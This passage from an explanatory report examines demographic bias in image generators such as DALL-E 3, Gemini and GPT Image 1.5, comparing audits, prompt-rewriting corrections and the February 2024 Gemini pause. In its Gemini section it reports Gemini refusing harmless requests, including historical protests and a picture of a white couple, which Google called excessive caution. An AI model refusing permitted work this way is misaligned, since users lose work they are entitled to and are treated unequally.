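| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 97% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 70% | 81% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 94% |
| Playground 2.5 | 91% | 88% |

The rewriting may explain why the prompt's language made so little difference to DALL-E 3. Klassert and colleagues note that DALL-E 3 translated German prompts into English, so the image model received English text either way. The figures for race are rough because the classifier had only four categories (white, Black, Asian and Indian) and had to put people who looked Latino or Middle Eastern into one of them.

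Within individual jobs, DALL-E 3's gender mix differed from an even split by 0.195 on average, where 0 is an even split and 0.5 is a single gender. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 0.381. Each prompt produced only four pictures. If the researchers scored each set of four separately, a generator that chose men and women at random would also have scored about 0.19, which would leave DALL-E 3 little room to improve. The researchers call its score comparable to DALL-E 2's in *DALL-Eval*, but that audit did not test DALL-E 2, so the comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI's models improved.

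Visitors to the researchers' website also compared pictures from pairs of models in 459 contests. They rated DALL-E 3 best on bias overall, though slightly behind Midjourney for English prompts. They rated it last on image quality.

### The same model name, opposite results

Other tests of DALL-E 3 found almost the reverse. Gisselbaek, Berger-Estilita and colleagues (2025) used DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT in October 2024 to make 400 pictures of hospital executives for *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*. Men made up 86.5% of the executives pictured, and white people 94.5%. All 300 of the chief executives, finance officers and medical officers were men. In US hospitals, men are 73% of chief executives, 65% of finance officers and 86% of medical officers.

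OpenAI reported similar results in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers a later image generator but includes tests of DALL-E 3 on prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person". In DALL-E 3's images of individuals, 86% of the people were men, 90% were white, and the share who were Black rounded to zero.

By contrast, *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Choi, Chung and Sun, 2026) found that women and people who did not look white were heavily overrepresented. In July and August 2024, the researchers generated 300 pictures of doctors who treat critically ill adults. Women made up 78% of the doctors DALL-E 3 drew, compared with 27% of such doctors in the United States. People who did not look white made up 90%, compared with 46%. The researchers suggest that a correction for bias may have gone too far, but they could not establish the cause.

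The classifier in *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2024) labeled 751 people as male and 123 as female, but only about half of all the people as white.

| Test of DALL-E 3 | Access | Men | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordero and colleagues | API | 48% | 47% |
| Klassert and colleagues, English prompts | Uncertain | About half | 43% |
| Choi and colleagues, doctors for adults | Uncertain | 22% | 10% |
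| *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* | Uncertain | 86% of those labeled | 49% |
| Gisselbaek and colleagues | ChatGPT | 86.5% | 94.5% |
| OpenAI, individuals | Through a language model | 86% | 90% |

The studies used different jobs, and the choice of job strongly affects the results. The basic wording is less likely to explain why their results differ, because Gisselbaek and colleagues asked for "a photo of the face of" each executive, and many of Klassert and colleagues' prompts used the same phrase.

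The rewriting may have differed too. OpenAI could change ChatGPT's instructions at any time without changing DALL-E 3 or its name, and its testers had already found that the API and ChatGPT could have different safeguards. In Alsudais's records, the API's rewriting often added gender and race. ChatGPT seems to have done so rarely, if at all, for the hospital executives. If it had added a gender to one in ten of those 300 prompts, split evenly between men and women, about 15 of the executives should have been women. The chance of getting no women would be about 1 in 5 million.

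Ferreira's images of pastors and judges, which all showed white men, also came from DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT. ChatGPT's correction may therefore have become weak or inactive by late 2024 while the API's still worked. This is an inference from the images, as OpenAI's 2025 report doesn't mention such a change. Each figure in the table describes a whole system at one moment, not the image model alone.

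### A CEO beside an assistant

A correction can also work in images of one person but fail in images of two. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) asked DALL-E 3 for pictures of one person at a time, in 20 jobs that people associate with men and 20 that they associate with women. They then paired one job of each kind in the same prompt, such as a CEO on the left and an assistant on the right.

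They scored the results as the percentage of people who matched the stereotype minus the percentage who went against it. An even split scores 0, a set in which everyone matches the stereotype scores 100, and a negative score means more people went against the stereotype than matched it.

| Jobs | One person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with men | −30 | 50 |
| Associated with women | 50 | 45 |
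| Average | 10 | 47 |

The score of −30 means that 65% of the people in the "male" jobs were women when pictured alone. In the paired pictures, about 75% of the people in those jobs were men. The low average for people pictured alone is also misleading, because DALL-E 3 generated mostly women for both kinds of job.

One possible reason is that a language model chooses its words partly from patterns in its training text, which may also pair a male CEO with a female assistant. Software that picks each person's gender at random from a weighted list would ignore their jobs. Wan and Chang did not test this explanation, and the image model alone could have caused the pattern.

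One of the two corrections they tested added a phrase to the prompt saying that people of any gender could hold the jobs, much like the one Bansal and colleagues had tried on Stable Diffusion. For the most stereotyped jobs, it cut the score from 92 to 26. In pairs that differed in rank, such as a manager and an intern in the same field, it changed the score from 19 to −11, which means the women now tended to have the senior role.

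The other correction, FairCritic, showed several finished pictures to a version of GPT-4 that can analyze images. If GPT-4 found a bias, it wrote new guidelines for the next round of pictures. This reduced the score for paired jobs from 47 to 2, and the score for rank from 19 to 5. FairCritic could respond to what DALL-E 3 had drawn, whereas OpenAI rewrote the prompt before there was a picture to check. But FairCritic requires generating and analyzing extra pictures, which would add to the delay that OpenAI had tried to limit.

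### What OpenAI reported about later models

In March 2025 OpenAI introduced 4o image generation, which is part of the GPT-4o language model and not a diffusion model. Its system card addendum has the most detailed figures of any OpenAI document discussed here. The company generated 20 pictures for each prompt and used automatic classifiers to count perceived gender, race and skin tone.

| Pictures of individuals | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
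|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |

The new model improved on every measure, but much more on race than on gender. For 54% of the prompts, all 20 pictures showed the same gender. If each picture had had a 79% chance of showing a man, fewer than 1% of prompts would have produced only one gender. The model must therefore have had a strong default gender for many prompts. Pictures of groups were more balanced, with 56% men, and every group prompt produced both men and women.

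OpenAI wrote that the figures did not imply a single correct mix. It hoped eventually to adapt the people in pictures from under-specified prompts to the user's location. It also planned to add more diverse examples to post-training, the stage after a model's initial training. This would change the model itself, whereas rewriting changes only the prompt.

OpenAI also tested whether the models made the opposite error, adding variety when the request implied a particular group, as in "the founding fathers". The people in the images matched OpenAI's expectations 97% of the time with 4o, up from 92% with DALL-E 3.

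OpenAI's next two system cards report no test of demographic skew or stereotyping, and neither says whether OpenAI carried out the post-training changes it had planned in 2025. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, reports how well the system blocked pictures that broke OpenAI's content rules. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, does the same for categories such as sexual content, hate and violence.

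OpenAI may still run such tests privately. Its published safety scores can't replace them, because those scores measure violations of content rules, and demographic skew doesn't violate any. An outside audit of GPT Image 1.5, an earlier model in this series, has examined who appears in images when the prompt doesn't specify demographics.

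## Gemini in February 2024: a correction applied where it did not belong

Early versions of OpenAI's prompt rewriting for DALL-E 3 sometimes added people or traits that didn't fit the request. Google made a similar mistake in public after it added image generation on February 1, 2024 to Bard, the chatbot it soon renamed Gemini. Google's *Bard's latest updates* described limits on violent and sexual pictures and filters against pictures of named people, but no correction for the race or gender of the people drawn. Three weeks later, Google turned off pictures of people after Gemini had drawn Black and Asian soldiers in the German army of the Nazi era.

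### From a Swedish woman to a German soldier

The first complaints were about prompts set in the present. The computer scientist Debarghya Das wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist" (Washington Examiner, 2024). Das, a former Google employee, had asked for women from several countries, including Sweden and the United States. According to Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, the results seemed to show mostly or only people of color.

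Users then tried historical subjects. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes a viral post in which the prompt "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" produced images of a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with darker skin, all in colonial clothes. A colleague of Robertson's at The Verge asked for a German soldier from 1943 and got what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. When Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s, Gemini produced "diverse" senators who seemed to include Black and Native American women, although the first woman in the Senate, who was white, did not serve until 1922.

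It is unclear how common such pictures were. People shared the most striking ones, and the Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced some of the best-known examples. When a Washington Post reporter asked for an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and several other present-day people, Gemini drew white people. Senator Lummis's office claimed in *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* that Gemini produced only "diverse" pictures of the Founding Fathers and other historical figures. But when Robertson asked for "the Founding Fathers" on February 21, Gemini produced groups of almost exclusively white men. Google said the same day that it was already working on historical pictures, so it may have changed something before that test.

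Gemini also refused some requests for images of white people. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that it would generate a "glamour shot" of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple but not of a white couple. This is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than a single odd picture, because only the description of the couple changed.

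### Google's two causes

On February 21 Jack Krawczyk, who managed the product, wrote that Google designed its image generation "to reflect our global user base" (Ars Technica, *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images*, 2024). He said Google would keep doing this for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, but would adjust it for historical ones. Google was therefore trying to match its users around the world, whereas OpenAI had named the world's population as its target for DALL-E 2. Google did not publish the mix it was aiming for.

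The next morning Google paused pictures of people. On February 23, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at the company, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to vary the people it drew without allowing for "cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also, he wrote, become "way more cautious than we intended" over time, and refused harmless prompts it wrongly treated as sensitive.

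The first cause explains the soldiers and senators, and the second explains at least some of the refusals. On the day of Raghavan's post, Gemini declined the Associated Press's requests for pictures of the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square, so its caution extended well beyond race. But general caution does not explain why Gemini would draw a Chinese couple but not a white one. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group, but he did not explain this difference or what had made the model more cautious "over time", when the feature was only three weeks old.

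Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and were completely unacceptable. According to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on February 26 that he hoped to restore the feature within a couple of weeks. Google took six months to restore it.

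Google announced on August 28 that Gemini would again generate images of people, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Paying users got the feature first, starting in English, with a new image model called Imagen 3. In *New in Gemini*, Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming and "clear product principles". It did not say whether it had removed the old correction, weakened it or taught the system to recognize historical requests. Because Google also replaced the image model, comparing pictures from before and after the pause would not show which change caused any difference.

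### What did Google tune?

Raghavan's post used the words "tuned" and "tuning", but NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* reported it as saying that Google had "fine-tuned" the image generator, and used a subheading about a "fine-tuning" error. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but "tuning" can also mean adjusting written instructions without changing any weights, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3.

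An executive order from the White House (2025) also blamed training. It said a major AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers because it was "trained to prioritize DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] requirements at the cost of accuracy". The order did not name the model, but the examples match Gemini's.

No reliable public source establishes whether Google changed weights, instructions or users' prompts. The evidence points mainly to the prompts. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* reported that ImageFX, another Google tool that used Imagen 2, produced historically accurate pictures. If both tools used the same version of Imagen 2, the correction must have been in Gemini's software rather than in the image model.

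Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post two possible explanations for Gemini's images. Google might have been adding words to prompts, turning "portrait of a chef" into "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might have generated more pictures than it needed, say ten, and shown the user the four with the darkest skin.

The second method, reordering, could only choose among pictures the model had already made. If Imagen 2 drew ten white soldiers, reordering them would not have put a Black soldier in the top four. Words added to the prompt explain the soldiers better, and they also fit Gemini's description of the senators as "diverse".

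Ars Technica also thought that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into prompts. It cited a user who claimed to have gotten Gemini to describe this process, but a chatbot can produce a plausible but false account of how it works.

*Google's Culture of Fear* (Solana) gives the most detailed account, though it relies on unnamed employees and is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies. By this account, Gemini sent each image request to a smaller language model that rewrote it. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become a request for several mechanics of specified races and genders. Google had trained the smaller model with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that reduces computation by training only a small set of added weights. The training examples came from a third language model, which had been given pages of instructions about diversity.

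If Solana is right, Google fine-tuned the model that rewrote prompts, which would not have changed the image generator itself. OpenAI tested a similar approach for DALL-E 3, using a fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

### Why a weak correction could cause many errors

Anyone can recognize the error in a single picture of a Black senator from 1800 and share it. A skew toward white firefighters appears only when someone counts many pictures, because no single one is wrong.

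Suppose software adds a race term to a quarter of all pictures, and three-quarters of those terms name a group other than white. If the image model draws 90% of firefighters as white by default, the new share is

$$0.75 \times 90\% + 0.25 \times 25\% \approx 74\%$$

Most firefighters would still look white. But if the same software handled a request for soldiers who should all be white, each picture would have a 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error in a set of four would be

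$$1 - (1 - 0.1875)^4 \approx 56\%$$

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a correction too weak to fix the skew in images of firefighters could still spoil more than half of the sets of soldier images. Weakening the correction would therefore have been a poor remedy. The software needed a way to detect prompts that should not be corrected.

### Bias, false history or carelessness

Some critics saw the pictures as a sign of hostility toward white people. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called Gemini's programming "racist" and "anti-civilizational". Solana wrote that the people working on Gemini were upset about Black and Asian Nazis but not about the missing white people. The refusals are the best evidence for this view, since Gemini treated the same request differently depending on race. But they don't show that anyone at Google intended this, and Raghavan acknowledged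 both the refusals and the inaccurate pictures in his post.

Other critics objected mainly to the false history. Robertson argued that depicting women of color in the 19th-century Senate erases the discrimination that kept them out. The Week's *Artificial history* similarly complained that, with the soldiers, Google had succeeded only in erasing real historical crimes. This objection doesn't depend on any view about Google's motives, and it also applies to the Black British slave traders that Midjourney drew for Alenichev and colleagues.

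Some examples were less false than others. The Washington Post noted that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain, and that several cardinals considered possible future popes were Black men from Africa. But Gemini also drew a woman as pope, which the Catholic Church does not allow. And even if some Vikings were Black, a set of pictures with few or no white Vikings misrepresents them as a group.

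In an essay for Time, Mitchell wrote that Google had rightly foreseen the risk of showing too many white people in neutral or positive scenes. But she thought it had failed to plan for other foreseeable uses, such as pictures of historically white groups, and so applied one approach to everything. She recommended working out in advance how people will use a system, including whether a user wants a historical picture or a varied one.

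Mitchell has relevant expertise but also a history with the company, which fired her after she helped write a report on the risks of language models. Hassabis came close to her view when he called the correction a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly", in remarks quoted by Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024). Solana's sources said people had warned the Gemini team about the problem before launch. If so, Google knew of the risk but failed to address it adequately.

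An image generator would need to account for place as well as recognize historical prompts. Baum and Villasenor point out in *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024) that realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should show different mixes of people. They also found signs that DALL-E 3's prompt rewriting depended on superficial wording. In their tests in March and April 2024, "a group of rich people" could become "a diverse group", while "rich people" was rewritten without any mention of diversity.

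For "a successful person", all 20 pictures showed someone who looked white, male and young. The rewritten prompts specified none of these traits, so they came from the image model. A system that responds to a phrase such as "a group of" can therefore miss prompts that need correcting, whereas Gemini changed prompts that didn't need it.

### Measuring the loss of accuracy

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much historical accuracy declines when a prompt asks for diversity. They wanted to include Gemini, but Google had stopped it from generating pictures of people, so they tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.

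Their test, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each names a group of people in a historical event and records which races or genders took part and which was most common. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, generated the events and groups, then labeled them using passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

The researchers asked for the faces of representative people in each group. They then repeated the request with one of two added phrases, adapted from Bianchi and colleagues and from Bansal and colleagues. In the first, they asked for people "from diverse racial groups" or the equivalent for gender. In the second, they stated that anyone could belong to the historical group, regardless of race or gender. A classifier sorted the faces into seven races and two genders.

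One score counts how many categories the picture got right, whether by including a group that took part or by leaving out one that did not:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correctly present} + \text{correctly absent}}{\text{all categories}}$$

Suppose everyone in a historical group was white, and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. Of the seven racial categories, white is correctly present and four others are correctly absent, so the accuracy is 5/7, or 71%. Another score measures excess variety by subtracting the number of races that took part from the number shown, then dividing by the number of categories, which gives (3 − 1)/7, or 29%.

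The table gives DALL-E 3's results, averaged over the two phrases. The last three rows are attempts to repair the damage.

| Prompt | Accuracy, race | Excess variety, race | Accuracy, gender | Excess variety, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 64.9% | 19.0% | 78.4% | 5.2% |
| With a diversity phrase | 56.5% | 29.7% | 70.7% | 21.2% |
| Phrase, plus "think step by step" | 63.9% | 22.3% | 70.9% | 22.5% |
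| Phrase, plus facts a language model recalls | 63.5% | 24.1% | 79.2% | 7.1% |
| Phrase, plus facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 69.0% | 14.7% | 78.4% | 4.7% |

The diversity phrases reduced accuracy by about eight percentage points for both race and gender. Wan and colleagues report this as an average loss of 11.03% relative to the original accuracy. They also report that excess variety rose by 181.66%, but this figure is large mainly because excess variety for gender started at only 5.2%. For race alone, the rise was about 57%.

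Stable Diffusion lost less accuracy, perhaps because it follows such instructions less closely. One row of the gender results is probably a copying error, since all four of DALL-E 3's scores with the first phrase exactly match Stable Diffusion's. DALL-E 3 scored similarly with the second phrase, so the error would not change the conclusion much.

In the race test, the phrases increased variety in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those. In the rest, measured accuracy didn't fall, perhaps because the real group had been more mixed than the original picture showed.

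DALL-E 3 was also often wrong before the researchers added anything to the prompts. OpenAI's API, which they used, may already have been adding race and gender, but Stable Diffusion, which has no such rewriting, scored almost the same on race, at 63.7%. Some of these errors probably came from the classifier. If it labeled a correctly drawn white senator as Latino, the picture's accuracy score would fall.

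### Looking up the facts first

Wan and colleagues call their remedy Fact-Augmented Intervention. Before DALL-E 3 generates an image, a language model adds information to the prompt about who took part in the event. In one version, this information comes from the language model's training. In the other, software retrieves Wikipedia passages, and the language model summarizes the information in them about race or gender.

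Telling the language model to think step by step recovered most of the lost accuracy for race but almost none for gender. The model could correctly write that only men took part in an event and then, because the prompt still included an instruction to add diversity, describe how to include women. Retrieved facts worked better, raising racial accuracy above its level for the original request and returning gender accuracy to its original level.

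The test favors retrieval, however, because the software searched Wikipedia the same way the researchers did when they created the correct answers. It could score well by finding the same passages, including any that were misleading. The researchers tested the remedy only on historical groups, so they don't show whether it would keep the intended variety for a prompt like "a CEO".

A product would have to decide when to look something up, and searching would add delay, which was OpenAI's reason for rejecting a second rewrite for DALL-E 3. The method still directly addresses the first cause Google gave, because it gives the system a basis for treating a 1943 soldier differently from someone walking a dog.

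### Who "a person" is in two later models

In February 2026, two years after the pause, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* reported on the pictures that a later Google model, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced from prompts that gave almost no information. Roberto Balestri of the University of Bologna used the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". He generated 400 pictures per prompt with each model, 3,200 in all.

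DeepFace, the program that Gupta and Brown had used on Stable Diffusion, labeled perceived gender and race. Separate software adjusted for lighting, measured facial skin color and matched it to the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

| Prompt | Men, Gemini | Men, GPT | Average skin tone, Gemini | Average skin tone, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 13.5% | 99.2% | 4.16 | 3.50 |
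| "a person" | 1.0% | 63.7% | 5.14 | 3.52 |
| "an individual" | 10.2% | 92.0% | 4.46 | 3.85 |
| "someone" | 0.5% | 27.5% | 4.49 | 3.42 |

Overall, 93.7% of the people Gemini drew were women and 70.6% of those GPT drew were men. GPT's total makes it look more balanced than it was, because the women it drew for "someone" partly offset the men it drew for the other prompts. GPT's disparity score is 0.41 across all pictures but averages 0.64 when calculated for each prompt separately, while Gemini's is 0.87 either way.

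DeepFace labeled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's pictures and 96.9% of those in GPT's as white. It labeled no one in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian. In GPT's pictures, it labeled 38 people as Black and six as Asian.

The skin-tone results are harder to interpret. The people Gemini drew had darker skin on average, but many of the women wore blush or other warm-toned makeup, which the software could measure as darker skin. Gemini's average for "a person" was near the middle of the Monk scale, which is surprising if nearly all of those people were white. DeepFace may have labeled some people with light brown skin as white. On another scale, which has six skin types, about nine in ten of the people GPT drew had one of the two lightest types, and none had either of the two darkest.

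Balestri suggests that Gemini's bias toward women may be an overcorrection for older models' bias toward men. This is a guess, and the racial results don't suggest a general attempt to increase diversity. A correction like the one from 2024 should have produced at least a few Black or Asian people in 1,600 pictures.

That contrast doesn't prove that Google dropped its correction. Balestri used the model through Google's API, and the Gemini app may handle prompts differently, as it apparently did in 2024. The prompts also didn't mention jobs, so the audit can't show whom either model would draw as a CEO or a nurse.

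OpenAI's tests of its earlier 4o image generator had found that 67% of individuals looked white, compared with 97% in Balestri's pictures from GPT Image 1.5. OpenAI used different prompts and classifiers, so the gap doesn't establish that the newer model was worse, but it shows that OpenAI's earlier improvement on race did not carry over to Balestri's four prompts.
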